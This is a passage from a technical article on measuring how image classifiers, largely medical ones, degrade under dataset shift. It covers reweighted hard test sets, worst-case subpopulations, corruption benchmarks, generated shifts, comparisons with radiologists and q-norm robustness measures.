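They then trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, and a simpler network on each kind of data, repeating every experiment 20 times. In one figure, accuracy on CIFAR10 falls from 77% for a convolutional network trained and tested on ordinary data to 69% for another trained and tested on the simple hard set. The second network scored 76.7% on ordinary images, so nearly all of the eight-point drop came from the harder test, and less than half a point came from the different training.

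The recovered figures show when reweighting works. All the networks in this table trained on the hard set named in the second column.

| Images and network | Hard set | Accuracy on hard set | Estimated ordinary accuracy | Measured ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Simple | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Balanced | 70.5% | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler | Simple | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
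| Fashion-MNIST, simpler | Balanced | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

For the simple sets, the estimate came within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy in all six pairings of network and collection. It was less accurate for the balanced sets, with an error of almost four points in the last row, because equalising the classes breaks the condition for recovery. If one type of clothing supplies most of the hardest images, a balanced set replaces many of them with other types, so the images at a given level are no longer typical of that level.

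Medical testers face the same problem when they add extra cancer cases to a test set, because that changes the balance of sick and healthy patients at each level. They can avoid it by keeping separate difficulty curves for the two groups.

Any recorded trait, such as age or scanner, can take the place of difficulty. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states that weighted results from one population match the results in another if, among people with the same recorded traits, scores and outcomes follow the same pattern in both. A tester with labelled data from both populations can easily check this. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the populations differ in some way that the recorded traits don't capture.

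The difficulty ratings are also somewhat suspect because they depend on which earlier models were used to produce them. An image that older networks misclassify may be easy for a newer design, and rating the images with different models changes the scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses fixed scales instead. It rates each question from 0 to 5 by how much of a particular ability the question requires, such as knowledge of natural science, and defines a model's ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Those scales cover only text, but tumour size in millimetres could serve as a similar scale in mammography.

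### The worst subpopulation of a given size

The methods so far require the tester to say which cases are hard. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method that identifies them from the data. For a given share of the patients, say 40%, it measures the model's performance on the subpopulation of that size where the model does worst. Repeating this as the share shrinks from 100% produces a degradation curve. Unlike the mixing line, this curve can bend, because the method chooses a new subpopulation at each size.

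The tester's choice of cases needs restrictions, or the result is trivial. If a model gets 5% of cases wrong and the tester may pick any cases, the worst 5% are its mistakes, and its error rate there is 100%. For a subpopulation of share s and an overall error rate e, the worst possible error rate is e/s, up to a maximum of 100%, so every model with the same overall error would get the same curve. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that under other limits on how cases are reweighted, the worst-case error also depends on the model only through its ordinary error when each answer counts only as right or wrong.

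Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore select patients by their recorded traits. They divide the traits into those that may shift, W, and those that must keep their usual distribution, Z. In a test of how doctors' habits affect a model, W might be whether a doctor ordered a blood test, and Z might be the patient's age and true diagnosis. The worst-case loss for a subpopulation of share s is

R(s) = max over h of E[h(W, Z) × L(W, Z)] / s

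Loss measures how wrong an answer is, and L(W, Z) is the model's average loss among patients with traits W and Z. The function h gives the fraction of those patients to include in the subpopulation. It must average s for every value of Z, so that the subpopulation has the same mix of ages and diagnoses as everyone else.

To estimate R(s), the method trains a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from the traits. For each value of Z, it finds the cutoff in predicted loss that separates the worst share s from the rest, and applies it to patients the model was not trained on. Errors in the predicted losses could bias the estimate, so a final step corrects it using the actual losses of the selected patients. This correction also allows ordinary confidence intervals, under certain technical conditions.

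The main experiment used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. The test set was 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors there ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. When the worst subpopulation made up 39% of the first hospital's data, its testing rate was also 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its measured accuracy at the second hospital.

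The close match is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals. It may also be partly luck, because the theory predicts only that accuracy at the second hospital should be no worse than the estimate. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time. The curve is more persuasive as a way to compare models. A second model, trained to withstand changes in testing habits, did better than the first when each was evaluated on its own worst subpopulation, and the difference was clear when that subpopulation made up 10% of patients or less.

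### Small shifts of a stated kind

A worst-case subpopulation can be a reasonable size and still be unrealistic. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe a simulated clinic where doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Suppose an evaluator looks for the 20% of patients on whom the classifier performs worst, keeping the usual balance of sick and healthy. There are enough tested healthy patients and untested sick patients to fill the whole group, so the worst case is a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

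Thams and colleagues instead have the tester say how a particular probability may change. They usually describe the change in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. Adding 0.88 to the log-odds of testing, for instance, turns a rate of 11% into 23%. The tester can apply the same change to everyone or use different amounts for sick and healthy patients. If δ is the list of all these changes, the objective is the largest average loss within a chosen limit λ:

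max E_δ[loss], with the length of δ no greater than λ

One way to estimate the loss under a given δ is importance sampling, which multiplies each case's loss by how much more common that case would become. A few cases can get enormous weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around the ordinary data instead:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g is the rate at which the loss starts to change as each probability shifts, and the matrix H describes how that rate changes. Computing both requires only the ordinary data. When the tester shifts the testing rate equally for everyone, g measures whether the model has larger losses on patients who had the test than on otherwise similar patients who didn't. Finding the worst δ for this quadratic formula is fast, even with many probabilities to change.

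They tried both methods on a classifier that judged gender from computer-generated faces. The generator let them control traits such as baldness and glasses, so they could produce new images under any shift and check the predictions. They allowed 31 changes in log-odds, with λ = 2, and repeated the search on 100 test sets. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 91.2%.

| Search method | Average predicted accuracy under the shift it found | Average true accuracy under that shift |
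|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Importance sampling | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The quadratic method found a more harmful shift than importance sampling in 96 of the 100 searches and predicted its effect much better. Importance sampling seems to have favored shifts that only looked harmful because a few heavily weighted cases happened to be errors. In one typical search, one of the changes raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests the classifier used baldness as a sign of gender.

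The approximation becomes less reliable as shifts grow, and the tester has to decide in advance what may change. For example, the tester can vary how many patients come from each scanner if the scanner was recorded, but the method can't show what happens when a scanner starts producing different images of the same patients.

### The smallest shift that does a set amount of harm

Both of these methods require the tester to choose the size of the shift, and few people have any intuition for whether λ should be 2 or 8. It is easier to say how many errors would be unacceptable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) turn the problem round in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. They fix an unacceptable average loss, y, and look for the smallest reweighting of the data that reaches it:

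I(y) = min over Q of KL(Q‖P), with E_Q[loss] ≥ y

In this formula, Q can be any reweighted version of the ordinary data P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger I(y) means a more stable model. The best weights are proportional to e^(λ × loss), where λ is now a single number that is increased until the average loss reaches y. A computer can find λ with a one-dimensional search, however many traits each patient has.

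In the invented example with three levels of difficulty, the hardened test lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 80.8%. The smallest reweighting of the levels that lowers accuracy by the same amount gives shares of about 36% easy, 23% medium and 40% hard, with a divergence of 0.588. The hardened test's shares of 35%, 25% and 40% have a divergence of 0.589, so its shift was close to the smallest that could cause this drop.

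Namkoong and colleagues applied the measure to models that use American health-survey answers to predict whether a low-income person has recently visited a doctor. They trained the models on data from 2015 and set the unacceptable error rate at 44.1%. They allowed only ten core traits, such as employment and health status, to shift, to avoid simply selecting the cases the models got wrong.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
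|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but the worst stability. On survey data from later years, its performance fell substantially, while logistic regression and the random forest held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. These results are better evidence than a simulated shift because the later data were real. The stability measure identified the fragile model but didn't help rank the other two, which did about equally well in those years despite very different stability scores.

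### Cases the data lack

None of these reweighting methods can create cases that the data lack. If the test set contains no images from a certain scanner, reweighting can't show how the classifier would handle such images. In Namkoong and colleagues' method, a shift toward those images has infinite divergence, so the search excludes it. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which can't show how a model would perform in intensive care because some of what happens there is never seen in the emergency department. A model may therefore look stable only because the test data are too uniform to include the cases it handles badly.

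Rare cases cause a milder form of the problem. In the sepsis study, about 210 of the 10,000 test patients had sepsis. The worst 5% subpopulation must keep the usual share of sepsis, so it would contain only about ten patients with the condition, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) get past the limit in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* by letting the search alter cases as well as reweight them. They look for the cheapest combination of the two that raises the average loss to a set level r. The cost of each case is

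θ₁ × weight × (size of the alteration)² + θ₂ × (penalty for changing the weight)

An altered case must keep its true label. Making θ₁ infinite rules out alterations and leaves only reweighting, while making θ₂ infinite rules out reweighting. When both are finite, the search can combine the two. To estimate the smallest shift that raises the weighted loss to r, a program looks for an altered version of each case that greatly increases the loss for a small change. It then gives more weight to the cases that have such versions, and adjusts the balance until the weighted loss reaches r. For neural networks, it alters each case through many small adjustments, much as an attacker would, so it may miss the smallest effective alterations and overestimate the model's stability.

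Blanchet and colleagues found that the ranking of models depends on the kind of shift. On an income-prediction task, networks trained to resist altered inputs were the most stable when the search mainly altered cases, but networks trained to focus on high-loss cases were when it mainly reweighted them. A tester who tries only one kind of shift may therefore choose the wrong model.

They also restricted the search to one feature at a time, to see which features a model depended on most. Using data on 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, they tested a logistic regression that was 70% accurate at predicting who would die. The two features that needed the least change to raise its error rate to 40% were being 70 or older and being 40 or younger. Results by age group supported this. The model was highly accurate for the youngest and oldest patients, but it did much worse on them when deaths and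 survivals were weighted equally. It appears to have mostly predicted survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms.

However, altered cases may not describe real people. The COVID-19 data recorded each age band as a separate yes-or-no feature, and the search changed one feature while holding the others fixed, so it could put a patient in two age bands at once or in none.

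## Changing each image by growing amounts

A tester can create cases that the data lack by altering the images. For example, a program might blur every mammogram in a test set a little, then a little more. Each version of the test set shows the same women and differs only in sharpness. Chuah and colleagues kept the rule for each alteration fixed and applied it to a growing share of their X-rays, so the expected error rates had to follow straight lines. When every image is altered by growing amounts, the degradation curve can take any shape, so a tester can't calculate the error rates for intermediate amounts from those at the two ends.

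### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose one change that could plausibly happen to these images, such as blur from a patient moving.
2. Set its levels before testing any classifier.
3. Apply every level to the same images.
4. Check at each level that the correct answer for each image still holds.
5. Run the frozen classifier on every level and score it at its fixed operating threshold.

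Using the same images throughout makes small drops easier to detect. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. After blurring, it gets 30 of those wrong but gets 10 right that it had missed, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The standard error of that two-point drop is about 0.6 points, because only the 40 images whose result changed add uncertainty. With a separate set of 1,000 images at each level, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

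### Stress tests on X-rays and skin lesions

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) ran a test of this kind on two medical tasks. For chest X-rays, they trained classifiers on 76,205 images from the CheXpert collection and tested them on 38,240 others from the same collection and on X-rays from another, MIMIC-CXR. For skin lesions, they used 52,710 images from five sites, 60% for training and the rest for testing.

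The test images were altered in five ways: contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which mostly lightens or darkens the middle tones. Each alteration had six levels, which made 30 altered versions of every image. All except blur ran in both directions, such as brighter and darker, so severity increased with distance from the original.

The team compared four designs. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34 are convolutional networks, while the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Swin Transformer divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. On unaltered CheXpert images, DenseNet-121 and ViT had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.89 for both fluid around the lungs and "no finding" in every patient group examined.

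In most cases, the alterations hardly changed AUC, but at a fixed threshold the true positive rate and the false positive rate often rose or fell together. As with the British mammography program, a graph of AUC alone would not have shown the problem.

The transformers' rates were much more stable than those of the convolutional networks, but Islam and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, may matter more than the design. All four networks had started from weights learned on ImageNet. When the researchers trained ViT from random weights instead, it was substantially less robust, although its AUC on unaltered X-rays fell by at most 0.02 in any patient group.

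Varying the gamma, contrast and brightness of the training images made DenseNet more robust to those changes, but on skin lesions the extra variation sometimes reduced robustness at particular sites. In the X-ray tests, the alterations affected under-represented groups, such as Black patients, differently from others, and some model designs did worse on women after training with the extra variation.

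Islam and colleagues found that performance changed monotonically as the alteration grew, so they plotted only one level in each direction, +2 and −2. This saves space when comparing several designs and patient groups, but a monotonic curve can still drop sharply beyond the plotted level, as it does for the invented mammography classifier A.

### Corruption benchmarks

Results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own alterations and levels. Most shared benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing".

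The first medical versions each covered one kind of image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, applied nine alterations to microscope images of tissue and found that these roughly doubled the error rates of various networks. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, extended the approach to 12 datasets from nine kinds of medical imaging. They matched the alterations to the equipment, adding air bubbles and stain deposits to tissue slides, a dermatoscope's black corners to skin images, and speckle noise to breast ultrasound.

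The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a common class can't dominate the result. To summarise how much a network declines under one alteration, Di Salvo and colleagues compare it with AlexNet, an older network:

relative drop = Σₛ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σₛ (Eₛ,AlexNet − E₀,AlexNet)

Here Eₛ is the balanced error at level s, E₀ is the error on unaltered images, and the sums run over the five levels. The final score is the average of this ratio over alterations and datasets, multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore always scores 100, and lower scores are better.

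| Network | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, altered | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60 |

The transformer, ViT-B/16, is clearly the most robust by either measure, but the other networks rank differently on the two measures. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet but has a worse relative drop, and the same is true of ResNet-50 compared with DenseNet-121. This is probably because the relative drop is an average of ratios. If an alteration barely affects AlexNet, the denominator is tiny, and a modest fall in another network produces a huge ratio.

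Both measures also average over the five severity levels, which hides how performance changes from one level to the next. The invented classifier A has an average sensitivity of 0.776 over severities 1 to 5, but a classifier that scored 0.776 at every level would have the same average. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an average rank for each network but treats it as a coarse signal, and also plots performance against severity separately for several alterations.

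A benchmark stops being a fair test once developers train on its alterations. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the benchmark's own alterations, its average AUC on the altered test images rose by 9.2 points. When they used different types of alteration for training and testing, for instance by leaving out all forms of blur in training and then testing on blur, the gain was 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 points from a general-purpose method. More than half of the larger gain therefore came from training on the same types of alteration used in the test.

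In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), Imam, Marew and Yaqub object that MedMNIST-C uses low-resolution images (224 pixels on each side) and different alterations for each kind of scan. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven alterations at five levels to five higher-resolution datasets, which makes 175 test sets. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) also uses MediMeta-C. Using the same alterations makes kinds of scan easier to compare, but it includes some unlikely faults. Zoom blur, for example, imitates a camera whose focus changes during the exposure, which cannot happen in an X-ray machine because it has no lens.

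### What a level means

Careful calibration doesn't make severity levels comparable between shift paths. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used image-similarity measures to set the levels of some alterations before testing any model, but it warns that equal levels of different alterations still aren't equally difficult.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that the same setting can even have opposite effects on two images. Extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore define severity by the result:

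v = 1 − (share of the original's visual information that survives)

A standard formula called visual information fidelity can be used to estimate v, the share of visual information an image has lost, from 0 for an intact image to 1 for one that has lost everything. One method generates altered images with random settings, groups them by v, and fits a smooth curve to the accuracy in each group. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole range of v. ImageNet-C's five levels leave much of that range uncovered. The formula works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't be used to calculate v for a rotated image.

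Visible change can be a poor guide to how much a shift harms a classifier. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) generated images in steps away from a training set, defining severity as the share of the new distribution that lies outside the old one. The images looked almost unchanged, so a scale of visible damage would rate all the test sets near zero, but the accuracy of many common networks fell steadily as severity increased.

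*Complexity-Driven Adversarial Validation for Corrupted Medical Imaging Data* (2026) measures severity without people or a trained classifier, by scoring how easily altered images can be separated from the originals. Across 12 medical datasets, changes in brightness and contrast shifted the data much more than noise or loss of focus did. But the score describes only the data, and a given classifier may depend on the fine detail that noise destroys.

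For a hospital, the most useful scale is often a physical one, such as radiation dose. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when chest X-rays use less radiation, which makes them noisier. Because taking several X-rays of each patient would have been unethical, they X-rayed a phantom, a dummy made of materials that imitate human tissue, at 15 combinations of voltage and exposure. They measured how noise varied with the dose, then added matching noise to patients' X-rays to imitate dose reductions of 50% and 75%. A radiologist checked a sample of the resulting images and found them realistic.

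The largest change in AUC was only 0.014. One reason is that the classifiers took images of at most 254 by 305 pixels, and shrinking the X-rays to that size removed much of the visible noise. A tester should therefore alter the full-size image and let the classifier's own software shrink it, because adding noise after shrinking would expose the classifier to far more noise than it would receive in use. The result doesn't establish that low doses are safe at a fixed threshold, because the team measured only AUC.

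### Changing images with a generator

Blur and noise are easy to calculate, but the effects of snow, ageing or a different scanner are harder. Image generators can produce these harder changes, and researchers have used them to make counterfactual images of patients as another scanner might have shown them. It is difficult to make the change grow smoothly while keeping everything else the same.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, do this for everyday objects with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image matching a description remains. They train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to capture the difference between, say, "a fox" and "a fox in heavy snow". They then add a multiple of these weights to the model's own:

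θₛ = θ + s × θ_LoRA

The scale s controls the strength of the shift. At 0 the model draws an ordinary fox, and the snow thickens as s rises. To keep the images similar, the team started from the same random noise each time and switched the adapter off during the earliest steps, which determine the overall layout. They trained 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts. Six shifts were weather or dust, and eight were styles, such as cartoons or paintings. The benchmark has 192,168 images at six scales from 0 to 2.5.

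Moving the slider up by 0.5 strengthened the intended effect in only 73% of cases, according to an automatic measure. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at scale 1.0, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. A flat curve at low scales may therefore mean only that the images have changed little.

A slider also makes it possible to record a failure point for each image, which is the lowest severity at which the classifier first gets it wrong:

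failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

X(s) is the image at scale s, f(X(s)) is the classifier's answer, and c is the correct class. Plotting how many images the classifier first gets wrong at each scale shows whether it fails gradually or all at once. Under snow, failures built up gradually, while under the cartoon style most occurred around scale 1.5.

Failure points can't be read directly from a degradation curve, because a classifier sometimes gets an image right again at a larger scale. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 images wrong at scale 1.0. At 1.5 it gets three of those right again but fails on eight new ones. Its error rate at 1.5 is 15%, although 18% of the images have reached their failure points. The spacing of the levels also limits precision. With steps of 0.5, a recorded failure point of 1.5 means the classifier first failed at a scale above 1.0 and no higher than 1.5, assuming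 it didn't briefly fail between earlier steps.

### Rankings that change with severity

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that which one is best can depend on the severity of the shift. Under the painting style, a standard Vision Transformer did better than its rivals at a low scale and worse at high ones. The averages over all 14 shifts give another clear example in the comparison between ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer that learned to match images with captions.

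| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The accuracies of ConvNeXt and CLIP cross between scales 1.5 and 2.0, so which model ranks higher can depend on the summary number used. ConvNeXt makes fewer errors in total (0.359 times as many as AlexNet, against 0.420 for CLIP), but its errors increase much more from their starting level (0.686 times AlexNet's increase, against 0.230). ConvNeXt is the better choice if mild shifts are expected, and there is some reason to prefer CLIP for severe ones.

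### Comparison with real weather

Dünkel and colleagues checked whether generated weather affects a classifier the way real weather does. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary images in OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs labelled with difficulties such as weather. They then tested it on OOD-CV's weather photographs and on their own generated weather images of the same ten kinds of object.

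On the generated images, accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with fog reducing it the most. On the 500 real weather photographs, accuracy was 68.4%, lower than on the generated images at any scale up to the maximum of 3.0. It was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog, but the fog figure has a standard error of about 10 points because there were only 24 fog photographs.

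Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs. Besides bad weather, many have partly hidden objects, poorer image quality or a different size. That explanation is plausible. When only the snow is varied and accuracy falls as it thickens, the snow is probably responsible, although a generator can change other things along with it. But adding snow alone can't reproduce a real snowy photograph that is also blurred and badly framed, so this curve would have greatly overestimated accuracy on the real photographs.

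### When the correct answer no longer holds

This kind of test goes wrong most seriously when the alteration removes what the label describes. If the fox in an image is no longer visible, the test wrongly counts a classifier's failure to find it as a mistake. These false errors become more common as severity rises, so even a perfect classifier's measured accuracy falls. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth severity level because it often hides the object.

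In a sample of generated snow and cartoon images, Dünkel and colleagues found that 2% no longer clearly showed their class at scale 1.0, and 29% no longer did at scale 2.5. Some abrupt failures may also occur because more than one label is reasonable. For example, ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is a reasonable answer for a cartoon dog.

Removing the bad images by hand would take too long, so the team built an automatic filter. Two of its four checks compare the image with a written description of the class, and the other two compare it with the unshifted version. The filter discards an image if it fails at least two checks. The team tested this filter and an older one, which uses only the written description, against human judgements.

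| Filter | Share of bad images caught | Share of good images lost |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Older filter | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The filters catch almost the same share of bad images and differ mainly in the good images they remove. Those removed by the older filter tend to be hard to classify, so losing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. The new filter may also be biased because it relies partly on CLIP. It may have removed images that the CLIP classifier would have got wrong, which would inflate that classifier's results at high scales.

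After filtering, people found that 3 of 300 randomly chosen images, or 1%, didn't show their class. If all such images in the benchmark were at the highest of its six scales, they would make up 6% of the images there. ConvNeXt-B lost 13 points by that scale, so label errors could explain much, but not all, of its fall.

Medical images are more vulnerable because the sign that determines the diagnosis can be tiny. Microcalcifications, specks of calcium that can indicate breast cancer, are so small that radiologists often zoom in to see them. Moderate blur can erase them with little effect on a score of similarity between the original and altered images. An alteration could also add a false sign of disease, since isolated bright pixels may resemble calcium.

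A woman still has cancer when blur has erased the tumour from her image, so the original label is right for measuring how many cancers a screening programme would miss with blurred images. It is wrong for measuring how well the classifier reads what the image still shows. A better classifier won't help if the tumour is invisible, so the programme needs to take the image again.

Experts should therefore inspect altered images at every level, without knowing the diagnosis, and pay particular attention to the smallest lesions. A tester can then end the curve at the last level where the signs remain visible, or label higher levels as tests of the whole process.

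### Radiologists on the same images

If radiologists also diagnose the altered images, their degradation curve can be compared with the classifier's. Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) did this with breast ultrasound in *DreamOn*. They trained ResNet-18 networks in seven ways to classify images as normal, benign or malignant. One of these methods, also called DreamOn, added generated training images that blend two classes. They then added noise at six levels, doubling it each time, and asked four radiologists to classify 30 images at each level and 30 without noise.

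All the networks did better than the radiologists on the original images, and several still did at the first three noise levels. From level 4 on, the radiologists did better than the networks. The table shows median balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.333.

| Noise level | Radiologists | Best network | Network with no extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.551 | 0.442 |
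| 5 | 0.617 | 0.469 | 0.413 |
| 6 | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.347 |

Lerch and colleagues set the highest noise level so that most networks would do no better than guessing. This choice did not ensure that the radiologists would do better, but even the weakest radiologist outperformed every network at the high levels. The exact gaps are uncertain because each level had only 30 images. The radiologists' accuracy rose between levels 1 and 3, which is hard to explain except by chance or practice during the test. They also agreed less with each other at the two highest levels, which suggests that the noise was hiding useful signs from them too.

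The comparison can show that images still contain enough information for a diagnosis. If radiologists can classify them well above chance, the classifier's errors aren't all due to missing evidence. But if radiologists fail, that doesn't show the information is gone, because a classifier may still detect patterns that people don't notice. The networks' lead on clean ultrasound images suggests that such patterns exist.

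Shen and colleagues expressed this kind of comparison as a number, using everyday photographs and 7,718 online participants. They take the area between the two curves wherever the human curve is above the model's, divide it by the whole area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1. A value of 0.9 means that the model's shortfalls add up to 10% of human performance. A separate index covers the severities where the model is ahead, so leads there can't offset shortfalls elsewhere. No model matched people over the whole range. Participants saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, which keeps the comparison with networks fair, but radiologists work under very different conditions.

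A human curve also doesn't show why a classifier fails. Blur may have removed the detail that the classifier uses, or the blurred images may differ too much from those it was trained on. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) separated these causes in mammography by also training networks on blurred images. If a network trained this way does well on blurred images, the information must have survived the blur.

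They blurred 720 mammography exams at nine levels, measured in millimetres on the breast. Ten radiologists each read every exam once, at a randomly chosen level, so that nobody could remember a sharper version. This left gaps in the data, which the team filled with a statistical model:

log-odds of calling an exam malignant = b + μ + γ + ν

In this formula, b is the starting level for a type of lesion, μ is the effect of the exam, γ is the effect of blur on that type of lesion, and ν is the radiologist's own tendency. Separating γ from the other terms gives the effect of blur even though no radiologist read the same exam at two levels of blur.

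For microcalcifications, blur harmed both radiologists and networks, and training on blurred images didn't significantly reduce the harm to the networks, as one would expect if blur erases the specks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse at telling malignant cases from the others. Networks trained on blurred images kept this ability, so the evidence was still in the images, and the ordinary networks had learned to depend on fine detail they didn't need.

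Averaging across the two types of lesion nearly hid these opposite results. In a 2020 preprint with the same title, the team merged the two types and found that radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust to blur. Testers should therefore draw separate curves for lesions that experts recognise in different ways, where there are enough cases. The reader study had only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the team had to group masses, asymmetries and tissue distortions together.

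## From random changes to the worst case

A tester can make a test harsher by enlarging the changes to the inputs, for example by blurring images more. Another way is to keep the set of allowed changes fixed and search it more thoroughly for a harmful one. This search ranges from picking changes at random to finding the one that does the most damage. Many classifiers handle random changes well but fail completely on the worst one. The results in between depend on how rare the harmful changes are and how hard they are to find.

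### A scale from the average to the maximum

The usual loss for an image classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A loss of 0.7 means a probability of about 50%, and a loss of 5 means less than 1%. Let L(δ) be the loss on an image after a change δ. The average loss is the mean of L(δ) over random changes, and the worst-case loss is its maximum over all allowed changes.

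Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both on one scale by using the q-norm of the loss:

‖L‖_q = (E[L(δ)^q])^(1/q)

To calculate it, the tester raises the loss under each random change to the power q, averages the results, and takes the q-th root. At q = 1 this gives the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and as q goes to infinity the result approaches the worst-case loss. The tester does this for each image separately, then averages over the images.

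Rare errors quickly come to dominate the q-norm as q grows. Suppose that one change in 1,000 causes an error, and that each error scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0. The average of the q-th powers is then 0.001 for every q, so the q-norm is 0.001^(1/q), which is 0.001 at q = 1, 0.50 at q = 10 and 0.93 at q = 100.

High values of q therefore penalise weaknesses that are spread across many images. A classifier that fails on one change in 1,000 for every image has an average error of 0.001, and so does one that fails on every change to one image in 1,000 and never on the rest. At q = 100, the first scores 0.93 and the second still scores 0.001.

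Rice and colleagues argue that most people want a measure between the average and the worst case. For example, random noise with a bell-shaped distribution has no maximum size, so the worst case is some extremely unlikely noise that wipes out the image, while typical noise is rarely harmful enough to reveal much. An intermediate q gives weight to uncommon damage without letting nearly impossible noise dominate the result. But q has no everyday meaning, so a hospital would have no obvious reason to choose 10 over 100.

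### Why random sampling fails, and what replaces it

A tester can estimate a q-norm by trying random changes and putting their losses into the formula. This works at q = 1 but not at large q, where the true value depends on changes that the sample will probably miss. If one change in 1,000 causes an error and the tester tries 500, there is a 61% chance that none of them causes an error. The estimate is then zero at every q, although the true value at q = 100 is 0.93. If the sample includes one harmful change, the estimate at q = 100 is 0.94. Harmful changes to real images can be far rarer than one in 1,000.

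Rice and colleagues use a method called path sampling, which moves gradually from typical changes to harmful ones:

1. Choose a series of evenly spaced numbers t, from 0 up to q.
2. For each t, draw a change with probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by L(δ)^t.
3. Record the loss for each change drawn.
4. Take the geometric mean of the recorded losses, which means multiplying all m of them together and taking the m-th root.

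At t = 0 the draws are purely random. As t rises, changes with a high loss become more likely. Those changes aren't known in advance, so the program makes each draw by moving from the previous one. Where possible, it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which combines random pushes with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

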